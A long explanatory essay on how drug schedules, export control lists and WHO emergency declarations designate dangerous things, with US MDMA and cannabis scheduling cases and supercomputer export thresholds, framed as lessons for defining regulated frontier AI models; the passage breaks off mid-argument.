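# How official bodies decide that something is dangerous enough to control, and what AI can learn from them

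## What it means to designate something as dangerous

Governments and international bodies have special rules for things they consider dangerous, such as certain drugs, toxic chemicals, military goods and disease outbreaks. Before such a rule can apply to a particular thing, someone with legal authority has to place that thing in the class the rule covers. This official act is a designation, and the agency, committee or conference of states with the power to perform it is a designation body. Designating a substance changes the law that applies to it without changing how poisonous it is. For example, a trader may now need a licence that wasn't required the day before.

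Four international systems work this way. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a body of 53 governments, places drugs in schedules under the United Nations drug conventions. These legal lists group substances by how strictly states must control them. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that includes many of the largest producers of arms and technology, maintains control lists of goods, software and technology that exporters need a licence to send abroad. The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention keep schedules of toxic chemicals and their ingredients. The Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) can declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), a formal alert about an epidemic or similar event that threatens to cross borders.

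Governments now face the same question with AI, because they want special rules for only the most dangerous models and must identify them. In June 2026 the United States created a class of "covered frontier models" through Executive Order 14409. Officials identify these models with a classified test of cyber capability. In *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), Wasil, Barnett and colleagues had already looked for lessons in older agreements on exports and on nuclear, chemical and biological risks.

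*Revising export control lists* (Evans, 2014) argues that an object's military significance depends on who holds it and for what purpose, so an export control list is more than a record of which things are dangerous. Experts sent by governments bargain over its wording, with their own industries in mind as well as security. On this view, officials who call the result "objective" are mostly closing off debate. This seems right about the wording but too strong about the danger, because the dose at which a nerve agent kills is not negotiable, even though governments can negotiate which agents to control and how to describe them.

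### From petition to delisting

Suppose a country has a Product Safety Board, and a firm there sells a fast-drying glue. Over one winter, a hospital treats three people who fainted while using the glue in closed rooms.

In this country, the law lets only hospitals and the health ministry start a case, so the hospital files a petition. Real systems restrict this right further. *Scheduling Procedures Under the International Drug Control Conventions* (2020), a guide from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), states that only a state party or WHO may open a case under the drug conventions of 1961 and 1971. Only states may put proposals to the Wassenaar Arrangement, though Evans notes that the idea often comes from a company that wants its product off the list or a licensing officer who cannot make sense of an entry.

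The petition then has to meet written criteria. Suppose the Board may restrict a product if it can cause serious injury in ordinary use and a warning label would not be enough. The first condition is about danger, but the second is about whether control is the right remedy, so a dangerous product may not qualify. Real criteria also combine these questions. Wassenaar members consider, among other things, whether buyers can get the item from a non-member and whether states can control it in practice.

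Who writes the criteria also matters. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper on drafting AI law, argues that an agency can revise its own definitions faster than a legislature can amend a statute, and with more technical knowledge, but that a statute has more democratic legitimacy and stands up better in court. Legislators can also split the task by defining a broad class themselves and leaving the detail to an agency.

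The Board sends the hospital's petition to a panel of toxicologists, who serve as the assessor, the body that judges the evidence. They measure the vapour in a closed room and find enough to make a person drowsy, but they also learn that two of the three patients had been drinking. Whether these findings are sufficient depends on the evidence standard, meaning how much proof, and of what kind, the law requires before anyone can make or lift a designation. The same findings would be too weak if the law required proof that the glue caused the fainting, but sufficient if it required only reasonable grounds for suspicion.

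The decider is the body that takes the binding decision, here the five members of the Board. The awkward question is whether they may overrule their toxicologists. The two older drug conventions differ on this point. Under the 1961 Convention, UNODC explains, the Commission may only accept or reject what WHO recommends. Under the 1971 Convention, it may choose another schedule, or none, for economic, social, legal or administrative reasons, but it must accept WHO's medical and scientific findings. A lawyer could fairly doubt that anyone could enforce this last rule, since members vote by a show of hands and don't have to explain their votes.

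The Board votes three to two to restrict the glue, so only licensed tradespeople may legally buy it. People who had no part in the decision then have to apply it. A customs officer opens a crate of tubes with an unfamiliar brand name and has to judge whether the contents match the entry on the list. Evans distinguishes the "item", which is a description on a list, from the object in the crate, and points out that matching one to the other always takes interpretation. Repeated disagreements between officials and companies about matches often prompt the next change to the list.

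Two years later the maker replaces the solvent and wants the restriction gone. Delisting means removing a thing from a list or moving it to a less strict class. The rules for it deserve as much attention as the rules for listing. For drugs, the procedure is the same for both. Under the 1971 Convention a change needs the votes of 36 of the Commission's 53 members, so 18 governments can block a listing or a delisting just by abstaining. Any party may ask the Economic and Social Council, a higher UN body, to review the decision, and the Council can reverse it. Export rules favor listing, because states may add items to their national versions of the multilateral lists but, by general understanding, may not remove any.

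A drug stays scheduled unless someone acts to remove it, but recommendations issued for a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) lapse by default. Under the amended International Health Regulations, which the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) reproduces, these recommendations expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them.

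| System | Designation body | Assessor | Decider | Voting rule | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug schedules | Commission on Narcotic Drugs | WHO, through an expert committee | The Commission | 1961 Convention: simple majority of votes cast. 1971 Convention: two-thirds of members | States must license the trade and limit use to medicine and science |
| Export control lists | Wassenaar Arrangement | Expert Group of state delegates | Plenary of member states | Consensus | Each state writes the item into national law; exporters need a licence |
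| Chemical weapons schedules | States parties to the Convention | Director-General, then Executive Council | States parties | Council's recommendation stands if no state objects in 90 days; otherwise the Conference decides | Verification, such as declarations and inspections |
| Health emergencies | WHO | Emergency Committee of experts | WHO Director-General | None; one person decides | Temporary recommendations, which do not bind states |

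Voting rules largely determine how quickly a body can act. One government can stop a change to the Wassenaar lists. Under Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, one objection only moves the decision to the next session of the Conference. Even an unopposed change can take about a year, since states have 90 days to object and the change then waits another 180 days before it takes effect. According to Evans, a Wassenaar proposal also takes a year or more to become national law. By contrast, the WHO Director-General gives the affected state 48 hours to agree that there is an emergency, and can then go to the Emergency Committee without that state's agreement.

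### Names, numbers and events

The Board could have written its restriction on the glue in different ways. It could have named the solvent, or restricted any tube of adhesive that gives off more than 50 milligrams of vapour an hour. Or, if a tanker of solvent overturned in a town, the Board could declare an emergency there without restricting the glue.

A shopkeeper can quickly check a list of named substances, but a chemist can alter a molecule slightly so that the list no longer covers it. Export officials have a similar problem with "positive" lists, which describe each item in exact technical terms. Evans writes that these lists make the rules clear to exporters, but officials must update them constantly, and a sufficiently exact description may double as a blueprint. Looser wording, such as "specially designed for military use", lasts longer but gives licensing officers more to argue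 about. An authority can also use class-wide control, which lists a whole family by description and covers everything that fits, including things nobody has yet made or tested. This covers the altered molecule, but also any harmless relatives that fit the description.

A threshold is a measurable value above which something is controlled. It is convenient because it uses an easily measured proxy for a danger that is hard to measure, but the proxy can miss the danger. The glue maker could sell smaller tubes, each just under 50 milligrams, and people would faint as before. For AI, legislators have set thresholds on the amount of computing used to train a model. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* calls this a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. As training methods improve, developers can build highly capable models with less computing, and the threshold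 begins to miss models its drafters wanted to cover. Controls often combine a name with a number. One Wassenaar entry names a type of infrared sensor and then restricts the control to wavelengths between 8,000 and 14,000 nanometres.

A declaration concerns an event at a particular time and place, so it should be temporary. Nobody can rerun an outbreak the way a toxicologist can retest a solvent, and the legal definition of a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) covers events that might "potentially" need a coordinated international response. The Director-General therefore has to judge what might happen, usually with poor data, and waiting for better data may defeat the purpose of an alarm.

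### Two ways to be wrong

A designation body can control something harmless, usually called a false positive, or miss something dangerous, a false negative. Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* uses "false positive" for heavy regulation of minor or non-existent risks and "false negative" for cases where early warnings existed and nobody acted.

Some arithmetic shows how the two errors bear on the evidence standard. Let *p* be the probability that the glue is dangerous, *M* the net harm from leaving it on open sale if it is, and *C* the cost of restricting it if it is not. Restriction is the better bet when *p* × *M* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which is to say when

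*p* > *C* / (*C* + *M*).

The level of proof the Board should require depends on the costs of being wrong. If a needless restriction would cost 1 million and a missed danger 9 million, the Board should act once it thinks the danger is more than 10% likely. If the figures were reversed, it should wait until it thinks the danger is more than 90% likely. *The Precautionary Principle as a Heuristic Patch* (Kaivanto and Kwon, 2015) criticises the customary 5% significance level in science, a fixed cut-off for ruling out chance, because it does not change with these costs, which are central to policy.

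*C* depends on what the Board does. A compulsory warning imposes a much smaller burden than a ban, so it needs less evidence. The US National Academies make a similar point about an older analysis that sorted substances into carcinogens and non-carcinogens. Substances vary in potency, and officials can usually justify a modest reduction in exposure more easily than a ban. One response is to have schedules of differing strictness. Another is temporary control, a fast designation that requires less evidence but lapses unless the body confirms it.

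Needless restrictions and missed dangers harm different people. A needless restriction immediately harms the glue maker, who knows exactly how much money it has lost, and carpenters, who have to buy something worse. A missed danger harms whoever faints next. Those people are scattered, do not yet know they will be affected, and may never learn what made them ill. This is one reason official bodies are slow to list something as dangerous. Another is the burden of proof, which often leads policymakers to respond to a warning only once somebody has estimated what inaction costs, according to Andersen and Clubb in *Understanding and accounting for the costs of inaction*.

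Once something is listed, officials' incentives shift from leaving it uncontrolled to keeping it controlled. An official who lifts the restrictions on a product that then injures someone is on record as having made that decision, while one who keeps a harmless product restricted may hear from its maker but not from the people who would have benefited, especially if the benefit is a medicine that was never developed. Control also reduces the supply of new evidence, since fewer people use the product and researchers may need permits to study it. The same body can therefore be slow both to list and to delist without being inconsistent.

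It is hard to measure how often official bodies restrict something needlessly. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) reviewed 88 cases that critics had put forward as false positives and accepted only four. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) welcomed the attempt but rejected the scoring because it counted highly uncertain risks as real ones. Cox has a point. Also, if a restriction works, the harm never appears, so a good decision later looks much like a needless one. The count is decent evidence that critics allege false alarms too freely, but it cannot give the rate of false alarms among all designations, because the 88 cases were drawn from critics' allegations and not from designations as a whole.

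### Pressure and capture

Mistakes of this kind can be honest. Capture, by contrast, happens when an industry, an agency or a government steers a decision for its own ends and against the stated criteria. Scholars mostly use the word for industry. Under Daniel Carpenter and David Moss's definition, quoted in the New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, capture occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. The public interest is hard to define, so Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests measuring policy against what the statute was meant to achieve. Moss and Carpenter also insist that capture comes in degrees. Pressure alone is not capture. If the glue maker sends the Board accurate measurements and the Board changes its mind, the process has worked.

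Industry presses hardest because a firm has far more to gain or lose from a regulatory decision than any member of the public. *Democracy and Industry Capture of the Executive* gives this standard account, in which firms pay for influence while the public fails to organise. Firms don't always push for leniency, since a firm may welcome restrictions on a rival's product. A designation body can't simply exclude companies, because they often know the technology best. Company experts attend Wassenaar meetings only as part of a state's delegation and must speak for the state. Evans observes that when they attend, it is most likely because the company's interests already coincide with the state's, so this safeguard seems rather weak.

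Governments bring their own interests to these decisions. Evans reports that several states have vetoed every list change in a given year to make a larger political point. They can do this because changes require consensus. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* page names Russia, Ukraine and the United States among the participants that must agree to a change. In a health emergency, the affected state has reason to fear for its trade and tourism. WHO must consult that state, which may also present its case to the Emergency Committee and should have at least one expert of its choosing on the committee. WHO needs the state's information, so it can hardly avoid contact that exposes it to pressure.

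The deciding agency's own interests are the easiest source of pressure to overlook. An agency that enforces a list may gain staff and money as the list grows. One that listed something twenty years ago has a reputation to defend, and one with too few inspectors may prefer not to list anything new. It helps to have one body assess the danger and another decide, but the separation can be partial. The WHO Director-General, for example, selects the members of the Emergency Committee, hears their views and then decides alone. The Health Regulations require the Director-General to send states the committee's membership and views along with the decision, and then to make them public, so outsiders can at least see when the decision differs from the committee's views.

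## 1961 to 1994: drug schedules and the burden of proof

Two treaties govern the international scheduling of drugs. The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961 covers opium, coca, cannabis and many synthetic painkillers, and the Convention on Psychotropic Substances of 1971 covers most other mind-altering drugs, such as amphetamines, barbiturates and LSD. Countries that join either treaty must write matching controls into their own law, usually with schedules of their own. The American schedules are useful to study because people who lose a scheduling case can challenge the decision in court, and judges explain in detail in their opinions what counted as proof.

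### The treaty procedure

A government that wants a drug listed, moved or removed notifies the UN Secretary-General and encloses its evidence. WHO may do the same. The Secretary-General circulates the notification, and WHO gives the file to its Expert Committee on Drug Dependence, a panel of pharmacologists, doctors and other specialists. In current practice the committee starts with a short pre-review to see whether the evidence is worth pursuing, then carries out a critical review and makes a recommendation. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs votes on it.

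Under the 1961 Convention, WHO has to find that a substance is "liable to similar abuse and productive of similar ill effects" as the drugs already in Schedule I or II, or that a chemist could convert it into one of them. The test compares a substance with drugs already listed rather than with a set level of danger. The diplomats who drew up the first lists, which included cannabis and coca leaf, did not have to apply this test to the substances on them, so any error in those lists can spread to similar drugs. The strictest list is Schedule IV, for drugs in Schedule I that are particularly harmful and have no substantial medical advantages to offset the harm.

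A substance can qualify for control under the 1971 Convention in two ways. WHO may find that it can cause dependence and also acts on the central nervous system strongly enough to cause hallucinations or disturb movement, thinking, behaviour, perception or mood. Or WHO may find that it can lead to abuse and ill effects similar to those of a substance already listed. In both cases, WHO also needs sufficient evidence that people are abusing the substance, or are likely to, on a scale that makes it a public health and social problem. WHO must also report on the drug's medical usefulness. Its guidelines reserve Schedule I, the treaty's strictest, for drugs that pose an especially serious risk and have little or no therapeutic use.

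The Commission can choose a different schedule from the one WHO recommends only under the 1971 Convention. Under the 1961 Convention, however, it may tell governments to apply Schedule I controls provisionally while WHO is still reviewing a new substance, so even this slow system allows temporary control. Decisions under the 1971 Convention take full effect after 180 days. During that time, a government may give notice that exceptional circumstances prevent it from applying all the controls to a newly listed substance, but it must still apply a reduced set.

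### The American statute

Congress passed the Controlled Substances Act in 1970 to replace many separate drug laws. It wrote the first schedules itself and put marijuana in Schedule I, alongside heroin. It left later changes to the Attorney General, who has delegated them since 1973 to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), a law enforcement agency. Any interested party may petition for a change, a right patients and doctors lack under the treaties.

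For each drug the DEA must consider eight factors:

1. its actual or relative potential for abuse;
2. the scientific evidence of its pharmacological effect;
3. the state of scientific knowledge about it;
4. how people have abused it in the past and how they abuse it now;
5. how widespread, long-lasting and serious that abuse is;
6. the risk to public health;
7. its tendency to cause psychological or physical dependence;
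8. whether it is an immediate precursor of a substance already under control.

The Act gives these factors no weights. They feed into three findings, and the findings determine the schedule.

| Schedule | Potential for abuse | Accepted medical use | Safety or dependence | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | High | None | No accepted safety under medical supervision | Heroin |
| II | High | Yes, perhaps with severe restrictions | Abuse may cause severe dependence | Fentanyl |
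| III | Less than I and II | Yes | Moderate or low physical dependence, or high psychological dependence | Ketamine |
| IV | Low relative to III | Yes | Limited dependence relative to III | Tramadol |
| V | Low relative to IV | Yes | Limited dependence relative to IV | Some codeine mixtures |

A drug can match different schedules in different columns. Mikos, in *Marijuana and the Tyrannies of Scheduling* (2024), imagines a drug whose potential for abuse fits Schedule III and whose risk of dependence fits Schedule V, but which has no accepted medical use. The Act contains no rule for this case. Since the 1970s, the DEA has held that a drug with no accepted medical use must go in Schedule I, because that is the only schedule for such drugs. But Schedule I is also for drugs with a high potential for abuse, which this drug lacks, and Mikos argues that the DEA's reading goes against the text.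 Under that reading, whether a drug went in Schedule I came to depend on the phrase "currently accepted medical use", which Congress had not defined.

Before it begins a case, the DEA must ask the health department for a scientific and medical evaluation and a recommendation. The department's advice binds the DEA on scientific and medical matters, and if the department recommends against controlling a drug, the DEA may not control it. According to Marks (2025), in *Separation of Drug Scheduling Powers*, everyone accepts this veto, but courts and agencies disagree about how far the rest of the advice binds the DEA. Marks thinks the advice can also limit the choice of schedule. Kreit (2026), in *How Marijuana Rescheduling Could Transform the Controlled Substances Act*, cites a 1975 handbook that called the arrangement "a hollow concession to the scientific community". Up to the end of 1972,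 the health secretary had not refused any Justice Department request for control.

Once the department has reported, people affected by the proposal can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, an official who takes evidence and recommends a decision. The DEA's Administrator can reject the recommendation. People affected can then challenge the Administrator's decision in a federal appeals court, which checks whether it follows the law and has a reasonable basis in the evidence but does not decide the scientific questions again.

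### Temporary control

This process takes years. By the early 1980s chemists were producing slightly altered versions of controlled drugs faster than officials could identify them, according to an abstract from the NCJRS, a US government reference service on criminal justice. In 1984 Congress let the Attorney General put a substance in Schedule I without a hearing or the usual findings if this was "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". Officials needed to consider only three of the eight factors: the pattern of abuse, its scale and the risk to public health. They had to give 30 days' notice and inform the health department. They could not use the power against a drug that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines, had approved or exempted for research.

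An emergency order lapsed after one year, or after eighteen months if an ordinary case was under way. Congress extended these limits to two and three years in 2012. The time limit did little for someone convicted before then. Congress barred direct court challenges to these orders, but the Supreme Court held in 1991 that defendants could contest an order at their own criminal trials.

In 1986 Congress went further and applied Schedule I penalties to "analogues", substances substantially similar in structure and effect to a drug in Schedule I or II, if the seller intended people to consume them. Prosecutors do not have to wait for a substance to be listed. The rule was a forerunner of the class-wide drug bans of the 2010s.

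### MDMA, 1984 to 1988

MDMA (ecstasy) was legal in the early 1980s, and some American psychiatrists were giving it to patients during psychotherapy. It was also spreading as a party drug. In January 1984 the DEA wrote a paper recommending Schedule I for MDMA, and in March sent it to the health department for evaluation.

The department was formally separate from the DEA, but its evaluation was poor and relied on the DEA's own analysis. An FDA official, Charles Tocus, searched the agency's files, found no mention of MDMA and reviewed the DEA's paper. The department corrected some typographical errors in the DEA's eight-factor analysis and agreed with its conclusion. It did not consult the FDA's own expert committee on drug abuse. FDA analysts also had a letter from the National Institute on Drug Abuse saying that the DEA's evidence did not support a finding of abuse potential in animals,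 but failed to pass it to the officials who made the recommendation.

The DEA published its proposal on 27 July 1984, according to MAPS's *Documents from the DEA Scheduling Hearing of MDMA, 1984-1988*, an archive kept by a group that campaigns for psychedelic research. Within weeks, several doctors and academics had asked for a hearing, including Lester Grinspoon, a Harvard Medical School psychiatrist who wanted to study MDMA as a treatment. While the hearing was in progress, the DEA used its new emergency power to place MDMA in Schedule I temporarily, effective 1 July 1985. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Court Overturns Drug Case Convictions* (1988) reported that the agency acted as evidence was growing that the drug could cause permanent nerve damage.

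The administrative law judge, Francis Young, heard 33 witnesses and received 95 exhibits. On 22 May 1986 he found that MDMA met none of the three criteria for Schedule I and recommended Schedule III. The agency's lawyers accused him of bias in response. The Administrator struck those accusations from the record, according to MAPS's *Introduction to the Legal Records of the DEA Administrative Law Judge Hearings*, but overruled Young. MDMA's permanent listing took effect on 13 November 1986, about seven weeks before the emergency order would have expired for good.

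The Administrator mainly argued that a drug has an accepted medical use only if the FDA has approved it for sale, and the FDA had not approved MDMA. Grinspoon appealed, and in September 1987 a federal appeals court in Boston threw out the listing. In *Lester Grinspoon, M.D., v. Drug Enforcement Administration*, Judge Coffin (1987) pointed out that the FDA can turn a drug down for reasons unrelated to whether it works, such as missing patent information or a misleading label. A drug can also lack approval because nobody applied. MDMA could not be patented, so no company had a reason to pay for an application. The Administrator's rule would also have made the hearing pointless, since no testimony from doctors could make up for the missing approval. The court concluded that FDA approval could prove that a drug had an accepted medical use, but that the Administrator could not treat a lack of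 approval as proof that it had none.

Grinspoon lost on everything else, and those parts of the ruling have mattered at least as much. One issue was whether MDMA had a "high" potential for abuse. A 1970 House committee report listed four signs, any one of which could show that a drug has some potential for abuse: people take it in amounts that endanger themselves or others, they divert it from legal supplies, they take it without medical advice, or it acts so much like a listed drug that the same abuse is likely. The DEA relied mostly on the fourth, making 46 findings that compared MDMA with drugs such as MDA, a close relative already in Schedule I. For instance, rats trained to recognise MDA also recognised MDMA.

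Grinspoon answered that chemical similarity is an unreliable guide to what a drug does in people. MDMA belongs to a family called the phenethylamines. Of the 28 known members, 17 were outside the American schedules at the end of 1983, and when WHO's Expert Committee reviewed those 17, it recommended control for only nine, including MDMA. The committee's chairman, Paul Grof, dissented on MDMA in its 1985 report, wanting to wait for data on medical usefulness, and the committee urged governments to make research on the drug easier. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs put MDMA in Schedule I of the 1971 Convention in early 1986, and the DEA's Administrator cited this in the final rule.

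Actual abuse of MDMA looked modest. DEA laboratories had identified 41 exhibits of the drug between 1972 and April 1985, about one in ten thousand of all their exhibits. The agency had found five laboratories capable of making it in quantity, compared with some 2,400 illicit drug laboratories seized between 1972 and 1983. But one DEA witness estimated that street sales had risen from 10,000 doses in 1978 to 30,000 a month in 1985. Coffin held that low current abuse was not decisive, because the statute refers to "potential" for abuse and Congress had not wanted officials to wait "until a number of lives have been destroyed". When respectable scientific evidence supported both sides, judges had to accept the agency's choice, even if they might have chosen differently.

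This standard requires little evidence for listing, which suits a drug that is spreading fast. Its weakness is that nearly every psychoactive drug resembles some listed drug in some way. Grinspoon noted that caffeine is also a stimulant.

Two appeals courts also invalidated the emergency listing on procedural grounds in 1987, as the Middle District of Florida's *United States v. Franz* (1993) recounts, and in May 1988 a third overturned the convictions of three men charged under it. By then this hardly affected MDMA's status. The drug had dropped out of Schedule I for a few months after the Boston ruling, but in February 1988 the DEA announced its return, with a new definition of accepted medical use. Although the courts had corrected the agency's reasoning twice, MDMA was still in Schedule I when Mikos wrote in 2024.

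### Cannabis, 1972 to 1994

The National Organization for the Reform of Marijuana Laws (NORML) petitioned in 1972 to have marijuana moved out of Schedule I, and the case lasted 22 years. Its first stage concerned the treaties, because the Controlled Substances Act lets the Attorney General skip the medical findings when an international obligation requires control. In 1977 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that this clause covers only the minimum control the treaty requires. Anything stricter needs the ordinary scientific and medical findings, as Kreit explains.

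Hearings on the evidence were not held until 1987 and 1988, again before Francis Young, and produced a stack of paper nearly five feet high. Young found that a "respectable minority" of American doctors accepted marijuana as a treatment, for example for the nausea that chemotherapy causes, and that this was enough for Schedule II. In December 1989 the Administrator called that standard "preposterous" and refused the petition. He instead applied the eight-part definition that the DEA had worked out for MDMA's return to Schedule I. It required, among other things, that a drug be generally available, appear in standard medical reference works and be used by a substantial segment of doctors.

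NORML and an allied group, the Alliance for Cannabis Therapeutics, went back to court. In *Alliance for Cannabis Therapeutics v. Drug Enforcement Administration* (April 1991), Judge Silberman accepted most of the definition but objected to those three requirements. Schedule I is meant to stop doctors from obtaining a drug easily, so he doubted that anyone could show that a Schedule I drug was in general use. He had a similar doubt about the reference works, since they may leave out drugs that doctors seldom prescribe. The court sent the case back for an explanation.

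A new Administrator, Robert Bonner, replied with a final order in the Federal Register (1992). He dropped general availability and use by doctors, conceding that a requirement of past use would freeze every Schedule I drug where it was. He also stopped treating reference works as a separate requirement. Five elements remained, and a drug without FDA approval had to satisfy every one:

1. Its chemistry is known, and manufacturers can reproduce it in standard doses.
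2. There are adequate studies of its safety.
3. Adequate and well-controlled studies prove that it works for a specific, recognised disorder.
4. Qualified experts accept it. FDA approval suffices, and otherwise there must be a national consensus of experts, which any "material conflict of opinion" rules out.
5. The scientific evidence is widely available, so that outside experts can judge it.

Bonner also listed kinds of evidence he would ignore, including isolated case reports, doctors' clinical impressions, and studies that tested anything other than the exact substance at issue or combined it with another. Marijuana failed all five elements. The plant contains over 400 identified chemicals, and the level of THC, its main active ingredient, varied from less than 0.2% to more than 10%. Several of the trials NORML relied on tested pure THC. State programmes had given marijuana to patients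 who were also taking their usual medicines, so nobody could tell which drug had helped.

Bonner was right about much of this evidence. The experience of a patient who takes two treatments at once proves little about either, and NORML's expert witnesses did badly under cross-examination. But the rule about exact substances seems inconsistent with the MDMA case. The DEA had used studies of related drugs as evidence that MDMA was dangerous, yet it refused to consider studies of marijuana's own main ingredient as evidence of benefit. Bonner explained that a chemical seldom acts the same way in a mixture as it does alone. Grinspoon had unsuccessfully raised much the same objection to inferring MDMA's effects from those of related drugs.

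The double standard may be defensible. If missing a dangerous drug does far more harm than missing a useful one, officials should need less evidence to list a drug than to delist it. The agency would have to estimate both harms to make this argument, but its orders in these two cases contain no such estimate.

In February 1994 the Washington court ended the case. Judge Buckley (1994), in *Alliance for Cannabis Therapeutics v. Drug Enforcement Administration*, held that an Administrator could reasonably prefer rigorous scientific proof to anecdotes, even from respected doctors. The court also no longer saw a problem with citing marijuana's absence from the reference works, because it took that point to rest on the plant's variable chemistry, not on how many doctors used it.

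### Does Schedule I keep drugs in Schedule I?

Critics say the arrangement is circular, because a drug can leave Schedule I only with the help of large controlled trials, which Schedule I makes harder to run. Researchers need the FDA's approval for their study plan and a special registration with the DEA, and they must meet stricter security and reporting rules than for drugs in the lower schedules. Volunteers are harder to find, and university ethics boards are warier. Grinspoon described these obstacles to the court in the MDMA case, and Coffin did not doubt that they would impede research.

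In 1986 the DEA answered that researchers still had "available avenues" for studying MDMA. Bonner was blunter in 1992, telling marijuana's supporters to sponsor proper trials instead of spending their money on lobbying and "perennial litigation". The Boston court found that the Administrator had considered the effect on research, which was all the agency needed, but it also held that the Act did not require him to. It reasoned that Congress had already weighed the value of research on dangerous drugs and decided that any drug meeting the three criteria belonged in Schedule I. In the terms of the glue example, the cost of a needless restriction, *C*, includes the loss of medicines that nobody develops, and the ruling allowed the DEA to leave that loss out of its calculation.

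The courts thus allowed an agency to demand proof that is slow and expensive to get, but not proof that its own controls make impossible to get, such as evidence that doctors widely prescribe a drug they cannot prescribe.

The record since 1970 supports the weaker form of the critics' charge. Mikos lists six drugs that left Schedule I after winning FDA approval, five of them between 1978 and 1993, so the rule is not strictly circular. The six include sufentanil and alfentanil, two powerful opioids used in anaesthesia, and dronabinol, a synthetic form of THC. The most recent, in 2018, was Epidiolex, a cannabis-derived epilepsy medicine that its manufacturer tested partly outside the United States. Mikos contrasts these with cocaine and phenobarbital, which Congress had put in lower schedules and the FDA approved decades later. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because doctors had been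 using both drugs since long before 1970.

When a drug left Schedule I, it was usually because a company had a product to sell. Kreit notes that in 1986 the DEA moved dronabinol only as an approved capsule containing sesame oil, and left THC itself in Schedule I. A drug that nobody can patent, as Grinspoon described MDMA, has no such sponsor. Grants to academics rarely cover trials on the scale the FDA expects, and a single randomised trial typically takes several years. The five-part test therefore favours drugs that someone can patent, even though money is not one of its criteria.

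The chemistry requirement is a separate obstacle for marijuana, and money would not remove it. Kreit argues that because plants vary in their chemistry, the plant as the Act defines it could never pass, however many trials succeeded. Bonner would have defended this result on the grounds that doctors need to know what dose they are giving. The further research that the DEA invited might therefore have got a standardised extract rescheduled, but not the plant the 1972 petitioners had asked about.

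The judges of 1991 and 1994 had to accept an agency's reading of an unclear statute it administered if that reading was reasonable, under a doctrine known as *Chevron*, after a 1984 Supreme Court case. They did not need to find that the DEA's reading of "currently accepted medical use" was the best one. In 2013 another D.C. Circuit panel deferred to the DEA again and agreed that adequate and well-controlled studies of marijuana did not exist. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024, so judges must now decide for themselves what the phrase means. By then the health department had applied a looser test to marijuana, in a review that President Biden requested in October 2022.

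## 1949 to 2017: export lists, computing thresholds and hacking software

Export officials accept availability as a reason to lift a control, unlike drug regulators, who do not take a drug off a schedule on the grounds that smugglers can get it easily. A government that forbids its own companies to sell a computer gains little if the buyer can get an equally fast one elsewhere. Export officials therefore have to judge both how dangerous a technology is and whether they can still keep it from anyone.

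### From CoCom to the Wassenaar Arrangement

In 1949 the United States and its allies founded the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep militarily useful goods away from the Soviet bloc. Its members kept a common list of controlled technology and could block one another's sales. In *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford study of computer exports, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) judged that the controls on fast computers had worked "beyond reasonable expectations", with few cases of hostile countries secretly acquiring and using Western machines. Successful smuggling is hard to count, but McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) point out in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* that when the bloc collapsed, its technology turned out to be in a woeful state.

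CoCom closed in 1994, partly because its members no longer agreed on which countries to target. The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996, with more members, including Russia, and weaker powers. It has no official target. Each government decides whether to license a sale, and the others cannot overrule it, even if one of them has just refused to sell the same thing to the same buyer. Members must report some of their sales and refusals, so the others can learn of such a sale afterwards.

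### How an item reaches the list

Wassenaar members keep one list of munitions and another of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. To change the dual-use list, a member submits a proposal, the Expert Group considers it, and the plenary, which usually meets in December, decides whether to adopt it. Members then put adopted changes into national law. Decisions require consensus, so every member has a veto, which Russia has used since 2022.

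The criteria for choosing dual-use items date from 1994 and start with military value. An item has to be a "major or key" element in making, using or improving the weapons on the munitions list. The Wassenaar Arrangement (2018) then gives four more points for governments to weigh:

- whether buyers can get the item from countries outside the Arrangement;
- whether governments can control its export effectively;
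- whether they can specify it clearly and objectively;
- whether another regime already controls it, in which case it should not normally go on this list as well.

A militarily valuable item can therefore stay off the list because it is on sale everywhere. A stricter test applies to the Sensitive List, a subset of the dual-use list that should leave out general commercial materials and components. But the criteria contain no figures, so a delegate can't learn from them how many foreign suppliers are too many, or how ineffective a control can be before it isn't worth having. Officials eventually needed figures for computers.

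### The two-bound method

Until the mid-1980s nearly every computer sale to a communist country needed a licence. That rule became impossible to enforce once factories around the world were making millions of personal computers, and in January 1985 the US Commerce Department dropped it for models such as the IBM PC-XT.

Supercomputers were easier to control, since almost all of them came from the United States and Japan. In 1984 the two governments agreed to coordinate exports of the ten or so fastest machines, which they listed by name. They did not publish the terms, and manufacturers came to see the licensing decisions as arbitrary. In 1991 the governments replaced the names with a threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second (Mtops), a speed that officials could calculate from a machine's hardware. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground*, published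 the same year, called fixed supercomputer thresholds obsolete. When Bill Clinton visited the workstation maker Silicon Graphics in February 1993, an employee complained that the company's products now counted as supercomputers. A year later the threshold rose to 1,500 Mtops.

The Commerce and Defense departments then commissioned the Stanford study to find a more defensible way of choosing the number. Goodman and colleagues started from three premises, all of which must hold for a threshold to make sense:

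1. Some important military problems need fast computers and cannot be solved properly without them.
2. Some countries of concern have the scientific and military skill to work on those problems.
3. Fast computers have features that make it possible to control them.

From these they derived a lower and an upper bound. Let *W* be the speed of the fastest computer that Western governments cannot in practice control, and *F* the speed of the fastest computers that countries of concern already have from other sources. The lower bound is whichever is larger:

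*L* = max(*W*, *F*).

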